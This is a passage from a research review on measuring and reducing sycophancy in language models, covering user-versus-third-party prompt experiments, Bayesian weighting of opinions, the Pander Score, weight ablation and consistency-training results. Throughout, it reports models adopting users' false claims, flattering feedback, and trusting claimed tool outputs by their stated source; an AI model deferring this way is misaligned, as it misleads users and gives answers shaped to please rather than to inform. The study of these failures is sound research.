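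The target P\* is also in tension with the premise, because it includes E but gives the opinion no weight. A model that gave an informed opinion appropriate weight would therefore appear to be making an error. Giving Anna's opinion no weight is partly defensible, because she believes in a deal because of E, and the model already has E. But her judgment that E is enough for a deal is itself some evidence about how strong E is.

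Like non-interference, consistency does not guarantee accuracy. Atwell and colleagues found only a very weak correlation between changes in Bayesian error and changes in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between stated probabilities and actual outcomes.

### Anna and the user

The user shift counts as sycophancy only if the two opinions deserve equal weight, and they may not. The user has presumably read the conversation they are asking about and might have taken part in it. The prompt gives no information about Anna except her first name. A careful reader could reasonably give the user's opinion somewhat more weight, or give Anna's more because the user thought it worth citing.

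A subtler problem is that the word "because" presents E differently depending on whose opinion it supports. A user who writes "I believe there will be a deal because both speakers are willing to compromise" is vouching for the willingness to compromise, while a user who writes that Anna believes it for that reason is only reporting her grounds, which may be mistaken. Part of the user shift could therefore come from the model trusting E more, in which case e has changed along with u. The third-party shift has a similar flaw, since the prompt with no opinion presents E as known and Anna's prompt presents it as her reason.

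*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates evidence from the user's opinion by using three prompts. One states a wrong opinion without evidence. The other two contain the same piece of evidence, presented as a reference note in one and after the words "I think" in the other. Comparing these two shows whether the evidence affects the answer differently when it comes from the user.

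*When Truth Is Overridden* matches the user and the third party more closely, using academic questions with known answers. The researchers gave both people the same credentials, so "I am a professor" in one prompt became "a professor" in the other, and the stated opinion was always wrong. All seven models agreed with the opinion more often when it was stated in the first person, by 13.6% on average. Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer frontier models, which were more likely to adopt a bare assertion from the user than the same assertion from a neutral third party.

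The same experiment suggests that the models did not weigh opinions sensibly as evidence. A Bayesian reasoner would give a professor's opinion more weight than a beginner's, but within each model the user's claimed expertise changed the agreement rate by no more than 4.4%.

### Three ways of asking for a number

A model's probabilities depend on how the experimenter asks for them. Atwell and colleagues asked directly for a percentage, sampled the direct question several times, and tried a "hybrid" question, which asked the model how many times it would say that the event will happen if it were asked ten times. The table gives the total shift in log odds under each method.

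| Model | Direct question | Direct, several samples | Hybrid question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.16 | 0.48 | −0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55 | 0.46 | 1.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Llama 3.2 1B is the most sycophantic model by the first method, but by the third it moves away from the user's opinion. GPT-4o-mini's shift more than doubles. Only Claude Haiku's shift stays low under every method, so the ranking of the other models depends as much on the question asked as on the models.

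The hybrid question is also flawed. It asks the model to predict its own answers, which need not equal the probability of the event, and it allows only whole numbers from 0 to 10. Its wording is better for the conversation task, though. All three prompts state the evidence as known and then add the opinion in a separate sentence, which avoids the problem with "because". The two methods therefore differ in both wording and format, and the table can't show which difference caused the reversals.

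Even a stable number might not match what the model tells people. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, argue that stated probabilities need not agree with the confidence the same model conveys in ordinary prose. They let models reply normally to prompts about 349 factual claims, such as whether daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious. Two other models then read each prompt and each reply and estimated how probable the writer seemed to think the claim was. For each claim, the researchers fitted a line

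log odds in the reply = α + β × log odds in the prompt

and the Pander Score is the average slope β, times 100. At a score of 28, a user who goes from sounding 20% sure to sounding 80% sure could move the model from about 40% to 60%.

GLM-5.2 had that score, the highest among the leading models of August 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the user, instead of discussing the claim, assigned a task that took it for granted, the leading models scored between 17 and 70. The readings of the replies correlated with human judgments at 0.77, which is good but leaves room for error in the size of the scores.

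The Pander Score doesn't compare the user's opinion with a third party's. Botas and colleagues instead chose claims on which an ordinary user is unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, and discarded prompts that contained new evidence or arguments. This assumes that a bare opinion provides no evidence, which is a fair approximation for public questions that researchers have studied at length but would be a poor one for a question about the user's own workplace.

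BASIL's tasks don't test settled facts. Besides conversations, they cover whether an action is moral and whether a behavior is socially acceptable, with the country where the behavior takes place as the evidence. The tasks are uncertain by design, because evidence can do little to shift a model that is already sure. The descriptive score doesn't require uncertain questions, so an experimenter could apply the same formula to chemistry questions.

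### Repairing the probabilities

Atwell and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. Calibration adjusts stated probabilities so that, for example, events that a model rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibrating only the priors made the Bayesian error worse, because the new priors no longer matched the model's other probabilities. They then scaled the later probabilities to match the new priors. If calibration lowers a prior from 40% to 25%, its odds fall by half, so the odds for a later probability of 70% are also halved, which lowers it to 54%. This scaling reduced the error both with and without the user's opinion.

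It did little to reduce sycophancy, as expected, since multiplying the odds in two runs by the same factor leaves the difference in log odds unchanged. Llama 3.2 1B's total shift fell from 1.161 to 1.150, and Claude Haiku's stayed at 0.152.

BASIL's other remedy was further training, tested on Llama 3.2 1B. BayesSFT trains the model to reproduce probabilities consistent with Bayes' rule, and BayesDPO trains it to prefer consistent answers to inconsistent ones. Both use the same target for all three prompts, so they teach the model to disregard Anna's opinion as well as the user's. This is closer to strict non-interference than the user shift requires.

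Both methods reduced Bayesian error, but only BayesDPO brought the shift closer to zero under every way of asking. With BayesDPO, the total shift went from 1.16 to 0.70 with the direct question, from 0.48 to 0.34 with several samples, and from −0.80 to 0.29 with the hybrid question. BayesSFT appeared to do much better on the direct question, with a shift of 0.03, but its shift was 0.79 after calibration. It also moved the shift further from zero with several samples, from 0.48 to 0.77, and with the hybrid question, from −0.80 to −1.05.

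## Changing who makes the claim: the in-context updating experiments

BASIL's third party is a stranger with a first name and no credentials. To find out how much it matters that a claim comes from the user, Shapira and colleagues, writing in October 2026, attributed the same claim to a much wider range of sources, from a friend to a textbook. They conclude that factual sycophancy is a failure within a general and mostly useful habit of revising answers when new information enters the conversation, which they call in-context updating. On this account, the model gives an unsupported assertion more weight than it deserves, and the user is one of many possible sources. The usual explanation is that training on human ratings teaches a model to seek the user's approval.

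### One wrong answer, many speakers

The main experiments used MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The researchers tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly in a neutral run, then added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, scored as most plausible. This probably produces higher sycophancy rates than picking a wrong option at random, as *When Truth Is Overridden* did.

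The endorsement came from the user ("I believe the answer is B"), an uncredentialed third party (such as a friend), an expert, a reference work, several sources in agreement, or a lookup tool the model had called. All of them influenced the models' answers. Credible sources did so far more often than the user, and the user was somewhat more persuasive than the friend. The pattern was similar when the claim came as a challenge to a correct answer the model had already given.

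Tool results were especially persuasive, but most models moved nearly as much when the user merely reported that a tool had returned the answer. These inputs differ greatly in integrity, because a user can't write to the tool's output but can type anything about it. Security systems label data by its actual source, while these models seem to respond mostly to the source stated in the text. Attributing the answer to the professor or the textbook has the same weakness, since the model can't check that either of them gave it.

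Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar response to rank in three small models. They gave the models medical exam questions with a hint attributing one wrong answer to a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. The higher the rank, the more often the models chose that answer. On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, the physician's hint cut accuracy to 15% in Llama 3.1 8B, 29% in Qwen3 8B and 34% in Gemma 2 9B. The user expressed no opinion, although the label "Hint:" may have suggested that the answer was meant to help.

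Credentials seem to have less influence when users claim them for themselves. In the trivia and science questions of Seo and colleagues, attributing a wrong answer to "an expert in this area" lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points, the second-largest drop of the 21 wordings. Yet it made almost no difference whether users called themselves experts. This fits poorly with the updating account, which predicts that apparent support should count no matter who has it. A model might reasonably give less weight to self-reported credentials, but the user's message is also the only evidence that the outside expert exists.

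Attributing a claim to the user can even make it less persuasive. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 60.7% of its mistakes when given evidence as a reference note, but 53.9% when the same evidence followed the words "I think". For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 53.7% and 40.0%. A model that responded only to the content would have scored the same both times, so this is also a failure of non-interference with respect to the speaker, in the opposite direction from sycophancy.

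### How much a source deserves

Shapira and colleagues also varied a source's stated accuracy while keeping its claim the same. The models followed an anonymous source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%.

The earlier calculation from Bayes' rule covered questions with two options. With k options, an endorsement from a source that is right with probability r, and otherwise picks evenly among the wrong options, should multiply the odds of the option it names by

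r(k − 1) / (1 − r).

MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten options, so the factor is 2.25 for a source that is right 20% of the time, 9 at 50% and 81 at 90%. Even the least accurate of these sources does better than random guessing. A model that is 95% sure of its answer and puts the other 5% on the endorsed option should keep its answer when either of the first two sources disagrees. It should switch when the third does, because it would then give the endorsed option an 81% chance of being right.

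Following a good source to a wrong answer can therefore be reasonable. Shapira and colleagues say that we should judge an update by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. The factor of 81 is too high, however, because sources make tempting mistakes more often than silly ones, and the source in the experiment endorsed a tempting one. If the source always chose that option when it was wrong, the factor would be 9, and the model should keep its original answer.

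In another experiment, a professor or another credible source endorsed one wrong answer and the user endorsed a different one in the same prompt. The researchers swapped the answers and the order of the two statements to cancel out any preference for a particular answer or position. When the models changed their answers, they sided with the credible source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. If the models had mainly been trying to please the user, they should have sided with the user more often. The comparison leaves out trials in which a model kept its correct answer, so it doesn't measure how easily the models gave in.

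### An answer the user will never see

The user who states an opinion also reads the reply, so a model might repeat the user's answer to be agreeable even if it internally treats that answer as wrong. If so, we would expect the model to answer differently when the user won't see the reply.

The researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both cases, they said the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief shifted the models' answers by a similar amount either way.

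The models might not have used the information about the audience, so the researchers checked whether they could. In one check, a model had to choose between RELAY, which earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, and SAFE, which earned 0.4 points regardless, so the better choice depended on the audience. Other versions made SAFE the better choice for both audiences, to catch a model that always picked RELAY when the user was the audience. These checks confirmed that the models could identify the audience and act on that information.

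This is good evidence that the models weren't judging, on each question, whether agreement would please someone, but weaker evidence about how the habit of agreeing arose. Training that rewarded agreement could have produced a general tendency to go along with users, whether or not one was watching. The instruction that only correctness counted may also have reduced any approval-seeking in both conditions, leaving a smaller difference to find.

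The context of a reply does seem to matter for moral judgments and opinions. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' independent evaluations of Reddit posts with their replies to the people who posted them. On the AITA forum, the verdicts differed significantly between the two for every model. On a forum for unpopular opinions, models that had partly agreed with a post often fully agreed in the reply or took no stance. But evaluating a post and answering its author are different tasks, so the audience may not be the only cause.

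### Resisting users and resisting corrections

If sycophancy is part of a general habit, models that rarely adopt answers endorsed by users should also rarely adopt answers endorsed by other sources. Shapira and colleagues tested this on a different mix of questions. The prompt endorsed a wrong answer on the half where the model's first answer was correct, and the correct answer on the half where the first answer was wrong. The table gives the share of endorsed answers that each model adopted, across both halves.

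| Model | Endorsed by the user | Endorsed by a credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

These rates include both giving in to false beliefs and accepting helpful corrections. If the two kinds of case count equally, Sonnet 5 adopted between 56% and 100% of the user's wrong answers, and Opus 5 adopted at most 42%. When the source was credible, Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the wrong answers, while Opus 5 accepted at most 54% of the correct ones.

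Opus 5 looks far better in the first column, but Sonnet 5 distinguishes more between the two kinds of speaker, with a gap of 20 points against 6 for Opus 5. The difference between the models is even larger in natural log odds, where the gaps are about 2.6 and 0.3. An ideal model would have a low rate in the first column and a high rate for helpful corrections in the second, and neither model has both.

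Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation across models may have a simpler explanation, which is that a model more confident in its first answer will be harder to sway, whoever is speaking. They therefore also changed one model at a time, using system prompts that warned against agreeing too readily with the user. They also tried activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals as it runs, on two smaller models with downloadable weights, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

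The prompts mentioned only the user, yet they also made models less willing to follow credible sources. The drops in the user's influence and the source's influence had a correlation of 0.87 for the four frontier models and 0.90 for the two smaller ones. A high correlation doesn't mean that the drops were equally large. If one remedy cut the user's influence by 40 points and the source's by 4, and another cut them by 20 and 2, the drops would be perfectly correlated, but both remedies would be good because they reduced the user's influence ten times as much as the source's. The correlations show that the two kinds of influence fall together, but whether a remedy does more good than harm depends on how far each one falls.

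### Removing a thousand weights

The researchers then looked inside the two smaller models for weights, the numbers a model learns in training, that support sycophancy. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the loss ℓ, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of a given answer. The estimate is

−w × ∂ℓ/∂w,

averaged over 512 examples in which the model had given in to the user. A large positive value means that removing the weight should make the sycophantic answer less likely. They protected the weights that mattered most for neutral questions and ordinary instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero. That is about one in ten million of the weights they could have chosen.

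On new questions with the same kinds of pressure, the rate of sycophantic answers fell from 57.4% to 37.5% for Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% for Qwen. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect. Across 12 tests of general ability, neither model's score fell by more than 3.7 points.

Removing the weights reduced the influence of outside sources and correct suggestions, even though none of the 512 examples contained either. The table shows how much an endorsement raised the log odds of the endorsed answer before and after the removal.

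| Endorsement | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source, wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| User, right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source, right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the operation reduced the effect of a user's wrong answer by 35% and the effect of a reliable source's correction by 53%, so it weakened useful updating more than sycophancy. In Qwen, the reductions were 42% and 25%, a much better result because sycophancy fell more than useful updating. The models could still learn from examples in the prompt, for instance what made-up category labels meant, so they had not stopped using context altogether.

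Finally, the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights selected, 38.8% in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen were also in the sycophancy set. For a selection based on recalling trivia, the overlap was only 1.0% and 0.7%. Repeating the sycophancy selection with fresh examples reproduced 84.7% and 69.9% of the weights, so the overlap between the two behaviors is a little under half the overlap between two sycophancy selections.

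This supports a shared mechanism but does not exclude separate ones. The trivia questions were also open-ended, whereas the other two sets were multiple-choice, with a claim about one of the options. Some of the shared weights might just make the model more likely to repeat an option that the prompt mentions. Testing a prompt that mentions an option without anyone endorsing it would help rule this out. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* also found shared components by a different method, and found that useful updating declined after training against sycophancy.

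Removing the weights did not make the models less flattering. The average rate of overly positive feedback on mathematics, arguments and poems rose from 49% to 50% in Llama and from 42% to 48% in Qwen. Flattery and deference on factual questions may well need separate fixes.

### When an opinion is evidence

These experiments create a dilemma for the non-interference definition. If a claim changes the model's answer no matter who makes it, a rule against the user's influence seems to target the wrong cause. A model could satisfy this rule by discounting every sentence that begins "I think" and still adopt the same false claim when the user attributes it to a professor. Forbidding influence from every source would be worse, because the model then couldn't accept a correction or use a search result.

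Non-interference concerns whether the answer depends on the user's opinion, not why it does, so the first objection is wrong to treat it as an explanation. Similarly, a program that prints everyone's password still violates a rule protecting yours. The cause matters to a developer who wants to fix the model, because training it to discount claims that use the word "I" would leave it open to influence from claims made by others.

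The second objection is stronger. The definition keeps the evidence e the same in both runs so that it doesn't forbid learning, but this assumes that an opinion is not evidence. Someone asking about the bus that stops outside their house probably knows something about it. If users are right more often than chance, their beliefs carry information, and a model that satisfied strict non-interference would have to ignore it.

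The best reply is that an unsupported claim deserves little weight from anyone, so a tester can allow for that weight and measure the excess:

excess = observed shift in log odds − ln[r(k − 1) / (1 − r)].

On a four-option question, a user who is right 70% of the time justifies a shift of 1.95. Llama shifted toward users' wrong answers by 5.59 on average, an excess of 3.64. Users who write "I believe the answer is B" would have to be right about 99% of the time to justify the whole shift. A source with 90% accuracy justifies a shift of only 3.30, but Llama shifted by 6.49 toward the wrong answers of sources described as reliable in the prompts. On these figures, Llama gives too much weight to both users and these sources, as Shapira and colleagues' account predicts.

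The calculation treats a model's probabilities as degrees of belief, which is doubtful when they are close to 0 or 1. Qwen's shift of 16.37 would be justified only if users were wrong about one time in four million. That figure mostly reflects how close Qwen's probabilities are to 0 or 1, so a tester should also check how often the answers change.

Someone also has to choose r before seeing the results. Shapira and colleagues leave open how much weight to give signals such as a user's confidence or claimed expertise, because the answer depends on the system's role and the stakes. The choice matters less in clear cases such as Llama's, where the shift is excessive whether users are right 60% or 90% of the time.

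Botas and colleagues don't need to choose r, because their Pander Score counts any influence as excess. Their two judge models found new evidence in only 0.6% and 1.5% of the prompts. Claude Fable 5 scored near zero, which shows that a current model can be almost unaffected by unsupported opinions in conversation. But the test doesn't include good corrections, so it can't distinguish a model that would accept them from one that would ignore them too. Opus 5's 27% is a reason to test models on both unsupported opinions and good corrections.

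### A definition with three conditions

A proposal from May 2026 builds the distinction between excessive and legitimate influence into the definition of sycophancy. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, require three things:

- **A user cue:** the user expresses or implies a belief, preference, assumption or view of themselves.
- **An alignment shift:** the response moves toward that cue.
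- **A loss of epistemic integrity:** the shift makes the response worse as a guide to the truth, for example by making it less accurate, overstating its certainty or leaving out a needed correction.

A model that changes its answer because the user supplied good evidence may meet the first two conditions, but not the third. A contrarian model violates non-interference but doesn't meet the second condition. The third condition doesn't require a factual error. In the running example, the share of correct answers rose from 60% to 70% when users believed B, and this could still count as sycophancy if the model had given up its independent judgment to agree with them.

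Three people applied the conditions to 48 invented conversations. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.46 for the cue, 0.64 for the shift, 0.72 for the loss of integrity and 0.67 for the final label. Encouragingly, the condition needing the most judgment had the highest agreement. However, two of the three annotators co-wrote the paper, and many of the conversations were written as clear examples of a single category.

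In one conversation, a user is certain that everyone at a meeting disliked their idea, and the model agrees. Li and colleagues wrote two variants of the user's message, one without the certainty and one in which the user suspects they are reading too much into the silence. They warn that such counterfactual prompts alone do not establish either the shift or the loss of integrity.

The warning is right about the loss of integrity. Paired runs can show that an answer depends on the user's opinion, but judging whether that makes the answer worse requires a separate standard, such as an answer key or a limit on how much weight the opinion deserves. Measuring the shift only requires running each version of the prompt enough times and taking the difference between the model's answers. An annotator can't measure it by reading a single conversation.

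Li and colleagues count citing an authority as a user cue, so the first two conditions hold when a user quotes a professor and Sonnet 5 abandons a correct answer. Whether the third holds depends on how much weight a professor's claim deserves when the model has only the user's word that the professor made it.

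## Training models to ignore the user's opinion

Developers can train a model to reduce an influence they can measure, and several groups have trained models toward something very close to non-interference. Pres and colleagues proposed their invariance constraint for the same purpose. The training results test the definition in a way that measurement alone can't, because they show what else changes in a model once the user's opinion stops affecting its answers.

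### Matching the neutral run

Consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way to related prompts. The version that works on outputs comes from Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They collected GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies to neutral prompts, added a user's suggested answer to each prompt, and fine-tuned the model to give its original reply to the new version. The target is the model's own earlier reply, right or wrong, so the method needs no answer key.

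For each target reply y, the training loss is −ln P(y | q, e, u), which is high when the model gives the neutral reply a low probability. In the running example, 40% of the neutral answers are A. If the model answers A 80% of the time to a user who believes A, its average loss is −0.4 ln 0.8 − 0.6 ln 0.2, or 1.05. The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the model answers A 40% of the time. So a perfectly trained model would give the original model's neutral probabilities for every opinion in the training set, and would therefore satisfy non-interference for those opinions. It would also keep the mistakes from the neutral runs, so in the example it would still be right only 60% of the time.

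Chua and colleagues chose the suggested option at random, so some suggestions were correct. If every suggestion were wrong, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggested. They also varied the wording of the suggestion and its place in the prompt.

On new sets of questions, the rate at which a suggestion drew GPT-3.5 Turbo to a particular wrong answer fell from 23% to 3%. Fine-tuning the model on its own neutral replies, without any suggestions, cut the rate to 16%, so learning to ignore opinions doesn't explain the whole drop. The training with suggestions also lowered the average rate for eight other influences, such as misleading examples and the challenge "Are you sure?", from 43% to 27%. For a wrong argument placed in the prompt, the rate fell only from 67% to 59%. An argument is part of the evidence e, so non-interference doesn't require the model to ignore it.

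Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, moved the target inside the model. As a model reads a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text. Activation consistency training minimizes

the average over layers and positions of ‖h(prompt with opinion) − h₀(neutral prompt)‖²

where h is the activations of the model in training and h₀ those of the original model. The average covers only the text that both prompts share after the opinion, because training on every position made the model's behavior diverge.

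The table gives the share of questions on which each model avoided the wrong answer that the user suggested.

| Model | Before training | Activation training | Output training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

Both methods clearly helped the Gemma models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of the three, had less room to improve, and its improvement from activation training is within the margin of error. Its accuracy on neutral questions fell from 90.3% to 87.8% with activation training and to 89.1% with output training. Some of its remaining failures are probably ordinary mistakes. Before training, Gemini got 9.7% of the neutral questions wrong, and if those errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options, about 3% of its answers would match the user's suggestion by chance.

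Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to ignore irrelevant information might learn to ignore too much. Their sycophancy test couldn't detect this, because the user's stated opinion was wrong in every case.

### Right opinions lose influence too

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (October 2026), Gupta, Zhang and Jin looked for what such tests miss. They compared four methods on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the same 1,213 multiple-choice training questions. Two were output and activation training. A third, from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), matches attention, which determines how much the model draws on each part of the text.

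The fourth method, from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), uses trial and error. The model answers each question 128 times with the user's opinion and 128 times without it. Let p be the share of answers that match the opinion in the first group and p₀ the share that give the same option in the second. Each answer in the first group then earns a reward of

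−(p − p₀)(y − p)

where y is 1 if the answer matches the opinion and 0 if it doesn't. In the running example, p is 0.8 and p₀ is 0.4 for a user who believes A, so an answer of A earns −0.08 and an answer of B earns 0.32. When the rates are equal, every answer earns zero. The reward therefore pushes the signed difference in rates toward zero.

Every training prompt began with the user's opinion, which was wrong on 974 questions and right on 239. Gupta and colleagues then measured two kinds of influence. Among questions the model gets right in a neutral run, harmful following is the share where a wrong opinion moves it to the user's answer. Among questions it gets wrong in a neutral run, helpful following is the share where a correct opinion moves it to the right answer. The main test used 400 new questions, with six wordings of the opinion in each of four positions.

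The first two columns of the table show the drop in each kind of following, in percentage points, averaged over wordings and positions. The last two show the share of harmful following that the training removed when the opinion came at the start or end of the prompt.

| Model and method | Fall in harmful following | Fall in helpful following | Harmful following removed, opinion first | Harmful following removed, opinion last |
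|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, outputs | 30 | 38 | 95% | 18% |
| Gemma, activations | 25 | 31 | 92% | 9% |
| Gemma, attention | 21 | 28 | 91% | 3% |
| Gemma, answer rates | 38 | 42 | 92% | 38% |
| Llama, outputs | 4 | 15 | 72% | −21% |
| Llama, activations | 19 | 25 | 93% | 7% |
| Llama, attention | 17 | 23 | 92% | 5% |
| Llama, answer rates | 38 | 47 | 97% | 62% |

Helpful following fell more than harmful following in every row. The ratio of the two falls was between 1.10 and 1.32 on Gemma and between 1.24 and 1.36 on Llama, apart from output training on Llama, which barely reduced harmful following. These ratios slightly overstate the imbalance because the original models followed correct opinions more often than wrong ones, so helpful following had further to fall. As proportions of the starting rates, the two falls were about equal on Gemma.

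Gupta and colleagues found a similar result in a comparison on the same questions. They took questions that a model answered wrongly both before and after training, and had the user name either the correct option or another wrong one. With output training, Gemma went from adopting the correct option 62% of the time to 6%, and from adopting the wrong one 57% of the time to 5%.

The training met its objective, since strict non-interference means the model doesn't follow the user's suggestions even when they would help. The training data even directly taught Gemma to reject good suggestions. On 144 of the 239 questions where the user was right, Gemma's neutral answer differed from the user's, and Gemma was trained to reproduce the neutral answer.

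### Could a model tell the difference?

It is reasonable to expect a model to follow right opinions and resist wrong ones, even though "I think it's B" looks the same whether the user is right or wrong. The model can be selective without recognizing who is right, by taking its own confidence into account.

If users are right 70% of the time on four-option questions, then by the earlier formula an opinion should multiply the odds of the named option by seven. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 90% and the user's wrong option 5% should keep its answer, since 7 × 5 is less than 90. A model that gives its own wrong answer 40% and the user's correct option 25% should switch, since 7 × 25 is more than 40. The opinion has the same weight in both cases, but it mostly changes answers held with low confidence. Training that sets the weight to zero prevents good corrections as well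 as bad ones.

Gupta and colleagues tried to train this kind of weighing directly. They shifted Gemma's neutral probabilities toward the user's option, as though users were right 80% of the time, and sampled new targets for output training. Harmful following fell by 19 points instead of 30, and helpful following by 28 instead of 38. The model resisted users less, but it was no more selective about when to follow them. Another variant used the answer key to correct the target whenever the user was right and the model wrong. This came closer to selective following, but helpful following still fell by 24 points and harmful following by 23. On Llama, neither variant clearly reduced harmful following.

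This is weaker evidence against the idea than it appears. Only 45% of Gemma's sampled neutral answers in the training set were correct, and a model needs some knowledge of a subject before its confidence can help it judge a suggestion. Larger models might learn more from the same targets. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that training only to resist persuasion destroyed a model's ability to accept correct suggestions, while training both to resist and to accept persuasion gave the best overall accuracy, including for a 70-billion-parameter model.

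### When the opinion comes last

Most of the protection disappeared when Gupta and colleagues moved the opinion from the start of the prompt to the end. Activation and attention training then removed less than a tenth of harmful following, and output training made Llama worse than it was before training. Many real users probably put their guess after the question, so a model could pass a test in the trained format and still follow most of these users' guesses.

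Opinions near the end had more influence before training, which might have explained the difference. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared wordings and positions that had influenced the original models about equally. On Llama, activation training still removed 82% of harmful following when the opinion came before the answer options and 17% when it came after them.

Answer-rate training held up best. Its advantage was real on Llama, but on Gemma it came partly from a bias toward answering D. The trained Gemma model answered D on 54% of neutral questions, which made it less likely to follow a user who suggested another letter. Under a stricter count that adjusts for this bias, answer-rate training removed only 10% of Gemma's harmful following when the opinion came at the end of the prompt, slightly less than output training.

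Gupta and colleagues varied the opinion's position during output training, as Chua and colleagues had, by putting it in all four places. This extended the protection to the end of the prompt on both models but did not make it more selective. On Llama, the rate of following helpful opinions at the end of the prompt fell by at least 30 points, and the protection against opinions at the start was only half as strong as before.

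Gupta and colleagues also examined a small group of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between positions in the text. Earlier work had found that these heads carry a suggestion to the point where the model answers. If training had removed this route, the remaining errors would have to arise some other way. To check, the researchers took the questions on which an opinion or another misleading hint still caused an error, and reset those heads to their values from the neutral run. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors, while resetting randomly chosen heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

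The surviving route doesn't violate non-interference, which concerns only the answer, but it helps explain why protection learned in one format fails in another. Activation and attention training made most of their changes in layers before these heads. This seems to have reduced how much of the user's opinion reached the heads in the trained format, while leaving them able to carry an opinion that reached them another way.

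### When the model is already sycophantic

Training a model to match its neutral run helps only if its answers in that run are good. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, made models sycophantic before applying consistency training. They fine-tuned the models on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The models then also confirmed incorrect answers.

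Activation training raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 points on average and lowered it in only 2 of 20 runs. Output training raised it by 10 points, but the results varied so much that the increase could be due to chance. Africa and Mani explain that the replies to the neutral prompts often already contained the sycophantic behavior, so the training reinforced it.

That explanation fits some forms of sycophancy better than others. Their example of a neutral prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and proposes no answer, so the model has no wrong answer to endorse. The model can still open its reply with praise or validation, which Africa and Mani found to be a fixed template in these models' replies. Learning to reproduce that template might make the model more likely to confirm whatever the user says next.

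Consistency training seems riskier early in a model's development, before its neutral replies are any good. Across their methods, it raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in Llama base models, which have had no training as assistants, but lowered it by only 0.2 points in the assistant versions. Irpan and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both worked with assistants.

### Pressure and evidence as separate requirements

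Since non-interference doesn't require a model to listen to anything, one remedy is to add a second condition that does. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, published such a definition in April 2026. For each question they wrote two bodies of evidence, e and e′, that support opposite answers. The user then asserts one of the answers with one of three levels of authority, such as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate. With u as the assertion, their two conditions are:

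- **Pressure independence:** P(Y | q, e, u) = P(Y | q, e, none) for every u.
- **Evidence responsiveness:** P(Y | q, e, u) ≠ P(Y | q, e′, u) for every u, including no assertion.

Pressure independence is non-interference in its original form, which is defined by deletion. Evidence responsiveness rules out a model that satisfies pressure independence by ignoring the whole prompt. As written, evidence responsiveness is a weak requirement, because any difference in the model's output satisfies it, even a tiny one or a move away from what the evidence supports.

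Mohsin and colleagues call a model sycophantic if it fails either condition. Their third definition adds up the failures:

S = 1[d(P(Y | q, e, u), P(Y | q, e, none)) > ε] + 1[d(P(Y | q, e, u), P(Y | q, e′, u)) < δ]

where d is a distance between answers in meaning, ε and δ are thresholds, and 1[…] is again 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one.

The second term shouldn't count as sycophancy. Under this definition, a model that answers "four" to "What is two plus two?" regardless of the essay accompanying the question would be sycophantic, even though its answer is correct and isn't an attempt to please the user. Ignoring a good measurement is a fault, but it is the same fault whether or not the user agrees with the measurement. Developers should require both properties but name the two failures separately. Separate names make the remedies clearer, since a sycophantic model should give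 less weight to assertions, while a model that ignores measurements should give more weight to evidence.

To train for both properties, Mohsin and colleagues used reinforcement learning with five reward terms. Each compares the model's reply with a text written in advance, usually the neutral reply based on the same evidence:

- **Pressure resistance** rewards a reply that doesn't contradict the neutral reply.
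- **Context fidelity** rewards a reply that follows from the neutral reply.
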